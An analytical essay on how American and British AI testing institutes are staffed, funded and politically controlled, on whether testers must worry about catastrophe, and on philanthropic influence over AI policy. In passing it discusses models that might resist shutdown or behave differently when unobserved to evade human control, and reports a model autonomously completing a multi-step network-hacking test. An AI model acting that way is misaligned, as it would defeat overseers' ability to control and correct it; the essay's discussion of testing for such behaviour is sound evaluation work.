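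The critics' fear connects political control with regulatory capture, which are otherwise separate problems. It isn't regulatory capture when politicians control an office for their own reasons, as they seem to have done with the publication halt. But an office under close political control has no defences of its own if companies win over the White House. The companies will not need to influence any of the testers, so checking where the testers used to work will not reveal the capture.

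The officials who took control also had less technical knowledge than the people they controlled. Senators had questioned Cairncross's lack of cybersecurity experience before confirming him. When the administration replaced him in November, Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* cited a person familiar with the decision who said he lacked the credentials for the job. His successor, Kirsten Davies, had been a senior cybersecurity executive at companies including Unilever.

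### The British institute

Rishi Sunak's government created the British institute in 2023 out of a taskforce led by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. Hogarth had invested in AI companies, including Anthropic, and agreed at the government's request to sell his personal holdings in firms that built the most capable models. The White House later let Sacks keep investments of this kind.

From the start, the institute recruited from AI companies. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to work at OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also has people who know the government well. Leung is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became interim director, according to Transformer. The institute works with the National Cyber Security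 Centre and shares its findings with other regulators.

UK AISI still names American models in its reports. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) covered a model that Anthropic had so far given to only about 40 organisations. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step test, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. A minister with no technical background can understand from these results that a model could take over a small, badly defended network by itself, and that none had managed it before.

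The institute also looks for vulnerabilities in models' safeguards before release. AI companies publish a system card or model card with each major model, describing its tests and known weaknesses. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered, but none from CAISI.

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
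| Funding, 2026 | About $15 million | Almost six times as much |
| Staff | Fewer than a third of UK AISI's | More than three times CAISI's |
| Power to compel companies | None | None |
| Director, July 2026 | Acting, after two departures since April | Interim, appointed September 2025 |
| Vulnerabilities credited to it in the two cards | None | Several in each |

Transformer, whose main funder is the foundation Coefficient Giving, wants a stronger CAISI, so it has a stake in the comparison. But the Associated Press gives similar figures, with an American budget of $10 million and a British one about eight times that, or roughly $80 million. Transformer puts the American budget at $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years, and it puts the British budget at almost six times that, or a little under $90 million. On Transformer's numbers, Britain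 also spends more per employee, though less than twice as much, which may help it compete for people whom AI companies would pay far more.

Money probably explains much of the difference in findings. Searching for ways around a model's safeguards takes many hours of skilled work, and an office three times the size can do more of it in the few weeks before a release. Congress has considered bills to give CAISI more money and a firmer legal basis, but a bigger budget would not have meant that CAISI was involved when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

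Influence can matter more than skill. Suppose an expert office finds 80% of the serious hazards in new models, but officials act on one finding in ten. A weaker office finds 20%, but officials act on half of what it reports. The weaker office leads to action on 10% of the hazards and the expert office on 8%. CAISI, which Transformer says has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, has been closer to the expert office in this example, with less influence than its staff deserve.

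Britain gave its institute influence without legal power by connecting its leaders to the people who make decisions. That closeness is risky, because a prime minister who wants investment from AI companies may not welcome a damaging report about one of them, and an official who advises that prime minister will know this. The White House plan to bring CAISI's leaders closer looks similar, but UK AISI was still publishing when it gained its access, whereas officials had already stopped CAISI from publishing about American models.

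The comparison is limited because there are only two institutes and their countries differ in many ways. For example, most frontier companies are American, so a harsh finding is more awkward for the US government than for the British one. But both institutes hired from the same few companies, and Leung and Christiano both came from OpenAI, so hiring from industry can't by itself explain why one institute has done so much better than the other.

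### Did the testers favour their old employers?

Burns was gone too soon to favour anyone. UK AISI's treatment of OpenAI is the best test for favouritism, because two of the institute's most senior people had worked there. The institute found several vulnerabilities in GPT-5.6, as it did in Anthropic's models, which one might not expect if they were protecting OpenAI. This counts against crude favouritism but doesn't rule out something milder, because nobody knows how many flaws the testers missed in each model or how hard they looked. The companies also write the system cards themselves, and listing problems that outsiders found and the company then fixed makes the company look careful.

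High scores on hacking tests are even weaker evidence that a tester is tough on AI companies. The finding that Mythos Preview could do what no earlier model had done was a warning, but it was also good publicity for the model. A tester might have been glad to publish it either to please Anthropic or to alarm the public. Vulnerabilities are a better measure of toughness, because they embarrass a company without making its model look impressive.

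Shared tests leave less room for bias. When the institutes run "The Last Ones" on a Chinese model and American ones, a tester's feelings about a company can't easily change how many steps each model completes. Those feelings can still affect which tests an institute runs, how long it keeps trying to break a safeguard, and whether it calls the result worrying.

There is hardly any evidence to examine for CAISI. If it had favoured OpenAI, Anthropic's card might have credited it with findings while OpenAI's did not, but neither card did. CAISI may have found nothing or reported problems in confidence, or the companies may have chosen not to mention them. The only sign of how strict it was with an American company that summer is an official's statement to Axios that it had rejected Anthropic's first fixes, and Anthropic's account suggests the opposite.

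None of this would reveal a bias that a whole office shared. Both institutes mostly ask how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards hold, and they give their findings to the developer so it can fix the problems. They seldom ask in public whether the company should release the model. Former company staff might find that division of labour natural, but testers who had never worked for a company would probably ask the same questions, because governments gave neither institute the power to stop a release.

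## Does useful expertise require concern about catastrophic risk?

A testing office mostly finds the dangers it looks for, and its experts choose what to look for partly by what they think is possible. Experts who think an AI catastrophe is impossible won't spend months designing a test for one, and will tend to read ambiguous results as reassuring. However skilled the staff are, they have almost no chance of finding a hazard that nobody tests for. A good reputation makes this worse, because the public will trust a clean report from a skilled office more than one from amateurs. A government could therefore weaken its regulation of existential risk by hiring very able people who don't take that risk seriously. Officials' faith in the safety of nuclear plants weakened regulation in a similar way in Japan before the Fukushima accident.

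People who say that expertise requires concern may mean that concern is part of knowing the subject, that it motivates experts to look for the danger, or that it shows they have studied the arguments. The claim about motivation holds up best.

### Is concern part of knowing the subject?

Nobody would call someone an earthquake expert if they didn't believe earthquakes could destroy buildings. Similarly, if advanced AI carries a substantial risk of extinction, an expert who puts that risk at zero has missed the most important fact about the technology.

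The comparison is flawed because nobody disputes the danger of earthquakes, while people with excellent credentials disagree widely about the danger of AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who thinks it is effectively zero. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of UK AISI, puts the risk of human extinction at about 50%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). If concern were part of expertise, a hiring panel would have to reject LeCun as insufficiently expert in AI, which would be absurd. And if the risk turned out to be negligible, the same reasoning would disqualify Irving.

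The claim is partly right, because a tester does need to know how a catastrophe is supposed to happen. One standard argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because these help achieve almost any goal. Someone who doesn't know this idea is unlikely to test whether a model resists shutdown. But a panel can check for that knowledge directly by asking applicants to explain the argument, say where it might fail and design a test for it, all of which a well-read sceptic could do.

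### Two evaluators with time for one more test

Suppose two equally skilled evaluators, Ana and Ben, are examining a new model and have time for one more test before its release. They could check whether the model helps with a particular kind of biological weapon. Or they could build a new test of whether it behaves differently when given signs that nobody is watching, which might mean it would evade human control.

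In this example, either test will find the problem it looks for if the problem is there. Ana and Ben agree that there is a 10% chance of a serious weapons problem and that finding one would be worth 100, so the weapons test is worth 10. They also agree that catching a model that hides its behaviour would be worth 1,000. But Ana thinks there is a 5% chance that this model does so, which makes the new test worth 50 to her, while Ben puts the chance at 0.1%, which makes it worth 1 to him. Ana therefore builds the new test and Ben runs the weapons test. Both choose the test they expect to be worth more, so an office staffed by people like Ben will never build the new test, even if nobody there is lazy or trying to please the company.

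Their beliefs also affect how they read results. Suppose someone else runs the new test and the model does something odd that a deceptive model is three times as likely to do as an honest one. By Bayes' rule, Ana's estimate should rise from 5% to about 14%, and Ben's from 0.1% to 0.3%. If both of them investigate anything above 1%, Ana will investigate and Ben will dismiss the result as a fluke. Ben would need three independent results of this kind before his estimate passed 1%.

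Motivation therefore matters more in AI testing than in a job like patent examination, where the office assigns the work and every application gets a decision. But the motivation needn't come from the person who does the testing. The head of the office can assign a new test to someone who isn't worried about catastrophic risk, and that person may build it very well. Doctors, similarly, routinely order tests for diseases they think a patient almost certainly doesn't have.

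### Can concern show that someone has studied the arguments?

An employer who can't judge what an applicant knows about AI risk might use the applicant's concern as a rough guide. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2024) offers a way to test that guide. It reports an October 2023 survey that collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues and asked how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about this a lot, 71% gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought about it little.

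Among researchers in this sample who had thought about the subject either a lot or a little, 64% had thought about it a lot. That share works out to about 79% among those above the 10% line and 44% among the rest, so concern is some evidence of having thought about the subject a lot. But if a government had hired from this group using the 10% line, about one in five of the people hired would have given the subject little thought, and the government would have turned away more than 300 less worried researchers who had thought about it a lot.

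Researchers can also arrive at a fairly alarming number without much study. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports in its *FAQ* that on a separate question about human extinction or permanent disempowerment, researchers who had thought little about the subject gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole group. Concern would become a worse guide once applicants learned that the employer was looking for it, because anyone can claim to be worried.

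### Ngo's case for competence

In July 2024 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that it was becoming less important whether decision-makers were already worried about AI. Ngo thought many people were making predictable mistakes because they didn't yet take very powerful AI seriously, and that they would make fewer as its abilities and dangers became less speculative. If most officials will come to worry anyway, a government gains little by choosing those who worry early, and more by choosing those who are "broadly competent" and can respond sensibly to confusing and stressful situations. Ngo also expected the AI safety movement's efforts to gain power to provoke a backlash, and he counted favouring worried people for jobs and grants among those efforts.

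One reader replied, without offering data, that people who dismiss AI risk probably lack some important kind of competence, especially if they work with the technology. The reader thought this was much less true of policy staff in Washington. Ngo answered, also without data, that people who take the risk seriously tend to lack a different kind, because being good at taking very abstract ideas seriously usually trades off against being good at acting in complicated, fast-moving situations.

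Other readers pointed out that OpenAI would probably benefit if the AI safety movement had less influence. One did not doubt Ngo's sincerity, but suspected that he still worked at OpenAI partly because his beliefs suited the company. This is the worry about cultural capture, applied to an argument about whom governments should hire. It is a reason to check Ngo's prediction against what has happened since.

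The US government's turn from a hands-off policy to reviewing models in 2026 supports the prediction that worry would spread. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained about AI regulation a year before he imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, so policy changed without someone more worried replacing him. The feud with Anthropic may have influenced the export controls, but the June order on voluntary testing applied to every company.

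Forecasters had expected governments to take longer. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that closed on 10 June. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. The export controls came two days after the survey closed. They were close to such a restriction but didn't count as one, because Anthropic had already released the models.

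However, officials worried only about dangers they had already seen. The June order's threshold covers hacking but not loss of control. Ngo's argument works for dangers that become clear before they cause the most harm. If the first clear sign of a danger is a disaster, even competent officials will act too late if they wait for evidence.

Officials can also become alarmed about a danger faster than they can prepare a test for it. UK AISI could measure how good Mythos Preview was at hacking because it already had suitable tests. Britain had set up the institute when such dangers were largely hypothetical, so the government's competent response in 2026 depended on people who had worried early. Ngo seems right about what the American government lacked. By the summer many of its officials were worried, but they responded by stopping their own testers from publishing.

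A later commenter on *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* raised a different objection, that Ngo and many of his readers had greatly underestimated how hard it would be to keep AI safety from dividing the political parties. On this view, the division will grow as the subject becomes more prominent, unless the United States changes its electoral system. Many competent officials would then feel bound to take their party's side rather than simply respond to evidence as it arrived.

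There was little sign of such a partisan split in August 2024, when Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults. Majorities of both Democrats (64%) and Republicans (55%) were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much (McClain, Kennedy et al., *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In 2026, a Republican senator and a Democratic congressman both objected when the White House silenced CAISI. If the parties do divide, a person's concern will mostly reflect how they vote, making it an even worse guide to what they have studied.

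### Do knowledge and concern go together?

To measure the relationship directly, Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who took part rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, then said how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

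Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The better people knew it, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated". But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The contrast was more striking for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that become more capable than people. Among those who knew that idea well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

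The choice of ideas makes such a link more likely, because people who worry about catastrophe wrote much of the AI safety literature. About a tenth of the respondents were AI safety researchers, who know the terms from their work and may have chosen that work because they were worried. Most of these researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about machine learning. The survey therefore links concern to knowledge of one body of writing, not to technical skill in general. Field also acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

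Larger surveys give very different impressions of how worried AI researchers are, mainly because they ask different questions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024, most of which included an answer to an open question about the respondent's greatest worry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) had 272 experts rate 24 risks over three rounds, in which they could read each other's reasons and change their minds. The table compares these results with those of Grace and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute.

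| Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5% |
| What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3,718 AI researchers, 2024 | 3% named existential risk; another 4% named alignment and control |
| How likely are dangerous AI capabilities to cause a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses? | Up to 272 AI experts, late 2025 | Mean 21.5% |
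| If AI progress is rapid, how likely is an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of humanity? | Panel of AI experts, mid-2026 | Median 10% |

One person could give all these answers without contradiction. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction may still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. A loss of $100 billion is also a far lower threshold than the death of a tenth of humanity.

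Researchers disagree about which kind of question is better. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability of extinction treats AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain they are. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer Grace and colleagues' questions after reading them because he thought many took a "doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did the same, the results would exaggerate concern. AI Impacts replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, that 95% of people who started the survey reached the end, and that 15% of those invited took part, compared with about 4% in O'Donovan and colleagues' final sample. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario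 Analysis* (2026) says such surveys may also be biased towards researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

How experts compare with the public also depends on the question asked. McClain and colleagues surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States, found through conference programmes. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 51% of the public. Yet 56% of the experts worried more about too little regulation than too much, nearly the same share as the public. These figures represent only the experts who replied, and their answers about AI in daily life are weak evidence of their views on extinction.

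The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, compared with 35% for the median member of the public. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records of prediction but needn't know much about AI, put it at 70%. This gives Ngo some support, because people with good general judgement were at least as worried as the specialists.

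### Learning or self-selection?

Field thinks some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. If so, people who learn about instrumental convergence become worried because they understand the argument. But people who are already worried are also more likely to read about it. Either would produce the correlation Field found between knowing the concept and being worried. People could also pick up both the vocabulary and the worry from colleagues, without examining the argument closely.

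One way to separate these explanations is to give people the arguments and see whether they change their minds. Field did this by randomly assigning each respondent one of four short texts. These included a news article that didn't mention extinction and an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, roughly 20 per text, and a few minutes of reading is a weak test of what months of study might do.

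A talk at Harvard in March 2026 had a clearer effect. The speaker, Nate Soares, runs the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had co-written a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the talk and a discussion of it. Nine of the 15 who had known a little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

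Hearing the arguments can make newcomers more worried, at least briefly. But these people had chosen to attend, and their median estimate was already around 50% before Soares spoke. There was no comparison group, and a persuasive sceptic might have moved newcomers the other way. Before the talk, people who knew more about the subject gave much the same estimates as people who knew less. That doesn't fit the simple idea that knowledge produces concern, though an audience drawn by the book's alarming title could easily hide such an effect.

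Studying AI may also affect how concerned people are about catastrophic risk. The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) found that students who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely to agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They may have learned something worrying in class, or they may have enrolled because they already thought AI would be important.

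Self-selection can also make experts as a group look less worried. People who conclude that AI is too dangerous may never join the field, or may leave it, as Geoffrey Hinton left Google. Surveys of people who still publish AI research will miss some of them.

McClain and colleagues found that 60% of AI experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in industry. Working at a company may build trust in the industry, or people who already trust the industry may be more likely to apply. In either case, a government that recruited at random from industry would get a group less suspicious of companies than one that recruited at random from universities.

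### Willingness to look

The best objection to requiring concern is that it selects people for their conclusion. An office that hires only people who expect a catastrophe will tend to find signs of one, and companies will dismiss its warnings because it hired people to give them. A third evaluator, who starts out 50% sure that a model is deceptive, would be slow to accept that it was safe, much as Ben is slow to notice a danger. It would take five independent results, each three times as likely from an honest model as from a deceptive one, to bring that estimate below 1%.

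But experts don't have to expect a catastrophe for the argument about motivation to hold. In the earlier example, the new test was the better choice for anyone who put the chance of deception above 1%, so someone at 5% and someone at 50% would both have built it. An estimate of exactly 0% or 100% would be useless, though, because no test result or other evidence could change it.

Many AI researchers seem willing to investigate a risk they think is exaggerated. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. A government that required its experts to consider the risk high would exclude these people, although they might be good at finding weaknesses in both alarming and reassuring results.

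Willingness isn't always enough, though. Ben was willing to build the new test if he had time for both, but he put it last. Grace and colleagues' median of 5% doesn't answer the question either, because it is for extinction from AI in general, and the chance that any one model is dangerously deceptive could be far lower. Concern therefore matters most in a small office, which has to drop the tests its staff think least likely to find anything. A larger office, such as UK AISI, can run more tests that its staff expect to find nothing.

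Everyone who tests models should therefore be willing to look for catastrophic risks and able to say what evidence would change their mind. At least some of the people who choose the tests should also think the danger likely enough to spend scarce time on it. Past work is better evidence of willingness to look for these risks than a stated probability. For example, a sceptic who has built a careful test for a danger they doubted has shown more willingness than an applicant who only says they are worried.

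## Can people worried about catastrophic risk also capture policy?

Some of the government testers in Washington who take catastrophic risk seriously have come through organisations that depend heavily on money from one couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. They are the main donors to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has long worked on the danger that future AI systems might pose to human survival.

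Critics make two charges that are easy to confuse, though either could be true without the other. One is that this network of funders and fellows has steered policy to suit its own beliefs, which would be special-interest capture. The other is that warnings of catastrophe benefit the largest AI companies, because the resulting rules cost smaller rivals more.

### The money and the posts

By October 2023, Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), an investigation for Politico. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created the year before. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on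 AI or biosecurity. A fourth, Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

The foundation also paid for research that the government relies on. It gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million before its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021. In spring 2023 it gave the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation, more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend it. RAND later received more, including $2.5 million in May 2025, partly for a training programme in technology policy, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

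Matheny has held positions across most of this network. He was CSET's first director, then a technology adviser in Joe Biden's White House, then head of RAND. In 2023 he joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. RAND told Bordelon that Matheny had no financial interest in the company and that funders could not influence its findings.

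The dates and amounts make it seem unlikely that this spending was meant to enrich Anthropic's investors. CSET got its first $55 million two years before Anthropic existed. CSET's $97 million total is more than three-quarters of the $124 million Anthropic raised in its 2021 funding round, so anyone hoping for a profit would have done better to buy more shares. Moskovitz promised to give away any returns, and in 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. These steps remove most of the personal motive, but an institutional tie remains because the charity has more to spend on AI policy when Anthropic does well.

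Belief explains the spending better. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme did not screen applicants for their views on long-term AI risk or pursue particular policies. According to an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document that Bordelon found, the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks but would not require applicants to hold any particular worldview. Even without screening, a fellowship that grew out of a foundation known for this concern will attract people who share it.

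Officials may not know how much of their advice has the same funder, which is a harder problem for the network. A senator who hears about extinction from an office fellow, a RAND witness and a CSET witness might count three independent opinions. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said this was because the plan wasn't final. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, told Bordelon that there should be full disclosure of where such fellows come from.

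Other critics feared that talk of extinction would crowd out action on bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on the Biden White House's AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress would act on AI once and then lose interest. Biden's executive order on AI, signed that October, doesn't fit this prediction well, because it required more than 100 actions across many policy areas. Congress passed very little on either kind of risk.

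Zwetsloot thought the government should have its own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower it, and hoped that programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. Fellows from a foundation can thus protect an office against one organised interest while exposing it to another, and the fewer other experts the office has, the more exposed it is.

### Cruz, Christiano and Buchanan

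Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up both charges in July 2024. He asked four federal agencies how they had carried out so much of Biden's order after hiring only 150 people for AI jobs, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. He suspected that the agencies had borrowed staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and concluded that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside".

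Cruz's letter to the Commerce Department (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) relies largely on press reports. It cites Bordelon's article for its claim that critics had raised "reasonable concerns" about the fellows. In 2026 the Washington Examiner quoted that phrase from Cruz as evidence of criticism. A reader of all three might think that a senator and a second newspaper had confirmed Bordelon's findings, when Cruz was partly repeating them. Cruz also inferred influence by "large AI technology companies" from the fact that a philanthropist paid the fellows, without showing that any company had directed them. But he had a good point about secrecy, because agencies didn't have to report these staff loans to the federal personnel office, which made it hard for Congress to learn how many there were.

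Cruz had better evidence of influence when he wrote to Matheny that September. In the Senate Commerce Committee letter, he cited Politico's report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for the order, especially for the section that made developers of powerful models report their safety tests. He added that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress. RAND had described its role as giving initial recommendations for some provisions. This is good evidence that RAND shaped the order, but it doesn't establish that RAND did so against the public interest. Cruz argued that mostly by linking AI safety to an alleged plan to censor Americans. Late in 2024 he turned to possible foreign influence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024).

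Cruz named Paul Christiano, among other officials, because of his past at OpenAI. Earlier that year, other critics had attacked Christiano for his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into AI risk. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* cited at least two anonymous sources in reporting that staff at the institute's parent agency were threatening to resign because they feared for its objectivity. Ars Technica later found no employee who had publicly suggested they might leave, though the Commerce Department doesn't comment on its staff. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the weapons-related testing the institute had to do.

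Christiano got the job and stayed on as an adviser after Donald Trump's officials dropped "safety" from the institute's name. Those officials had no sympathy for effective altruism, so they presumably valued his technical skill. This counts against the idea that he was useful only to the movement, though it doesn't prove his tests were impartial.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) describes one of these appointments in more detail. While in the White House, Matheny borrowed Ben Buchanan from CSET to help write AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed Georgetown every month. Because taxpayers bore the cost, this is a weaker case of outside funding than Reich's, whose salary Stanford paid. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President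 Biden and the senior White House staff."

The Examiner itself cautions that these ties don't show that CSET or its donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them. Even if Buchanan wasn't taking orders, the donors could still have influence, because their money helps determine which experts have posts, publications and contacts when a White House starts hiring.

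### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how two different groups can support the same regulation. Baptists wanted the law to ban alcohol sales on Sundays for moral reasons, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass it. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted to keep the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. In AI the Baptists would be people who sincerely fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be companies that hope safety rules will hold back their rivals.

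Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had a similar fear in 2023. She told Bordelon that a licensing regime would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and other leaders because only some companies would be able to cope with it. The reasoning is that fixed costs take up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If a licence required a $5 million audit, a company with $50 million in annual revenue would spend 10% of it on the audit, while one with $5 billion would spend 0.1%.

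Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules for frontier models would impose costs on rich companies but not on start-ups building less dangerous systems. Both arguments can be right about different firms. A small company with a modest model would gain from the exemption, but one trying to catch up with OpenAI would face the full cost before it had OpenAI's income. OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Congress never passed the plan, so it did not result in captured policy.

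In October 2025, David Sacks directly accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later, Anthropic's chief executive responded in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had backed, exempted firms with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no business sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

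The pattern of support for SB 53 fits Amodei's account better than Sacks's. AI safety groups, labour organisations and Anthropic backed the bill, according to the California State Assembly, while several technology and business associations opposed it or demanded changes. If the bill had mainly protected large companies, more of them should have backed it. Anthropic may still have gained an advantage over its large rivals, because the law required developers to publish safety policies and Anthropic already had one, but that advantage would be much smaller than the one Sacks alleged.

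Anthropic has also asked for weaker rules. Amodei told KQED that an earlier California bill relied on tests that would go out of date (*SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*), and Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* accuses the company of watering down past bills. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so people in Moskovitz's network do sometimes criticize the company he invested in.

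By September 2026 Sacks was accusing OpenAI as well. Amodei had proposed that the leading companies slow down together and give desks in their offices to outside evaluators such as METR, and Altman had agreed. Sacks told them to "go ahead" in a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He argued that the two companies had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission, so demanding regulation first would suggest another attempt at capture.

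This overlooks why a company might hesitate to slow down alone. If either OpenAI or Anthropic did, the other could take its customers, and a private agreement between them to slow down could break antitrust law. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column that sides with Sacks, accepts that talks on such an agreement would be an antitrust problem without the government. Its better argument is that Amodei asked for audits, whose cost a large company can easily absorb, but said nothing about liability for harm, which would grow with the damage a product did. A company that wanted strict rules for everyone, including itself, could ask for both.

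The column also combines the two charges, saying that Anthropic's owners fund the movement to regulate the company and that METR would end up as the evaluator. Some of its details are doubtful. It says that Moskovitz led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, but Bordelon reported only that he took part. METR's later review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report found that the company had understated how fast its research was speeding up, which is not what one would expect from a captive evaluator.

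### Who gains from the accusation?

An accusation of capture can serve commercial interests too. A company that wants no rules can avoid arguing that its models are safe by saying that its competitors wrote the rules. Sacks had investments that stood to gain from lighter regulation. He may still have been sincere and right, but so may Amodei. Birhane and colleagues found that arguments against regulation, such as the claim that it stifles innovation, were among the most common forms of influence in their sample of news stories.

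Sacks had a stronger case in July 2026, when some officials wanted to restrict Chinese AI models and he said that the push mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight reignites* reported that Chinese models had made up more than 30% of weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among models, since February, up from an average of 11% the previous year. They could cost as little as 18 cents for an amount of text that cost about $4 on comparable American models. A ban would have sent much of that business back to American companies. But the officials who wanted it were worried about national security. The same government had also blacklisted Anthropic at the Pentagon and ordered the company to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models, which would be strange if Anthropic controlled the government.

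The language of safety can also help companies avoid rules altogether. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) examine techniques, including model evaluations and alignment methods, that companies present as answers to concerns about privacy, fairness and safety. They argue that these techniques also give companies legal influence they can use against oversight. For example, if a company publishes an impressive set of tests just as a legislature debates mandatory ones, lawmakers may decide that the problem is already being handled, even though the company chose the tests and can drop them later.

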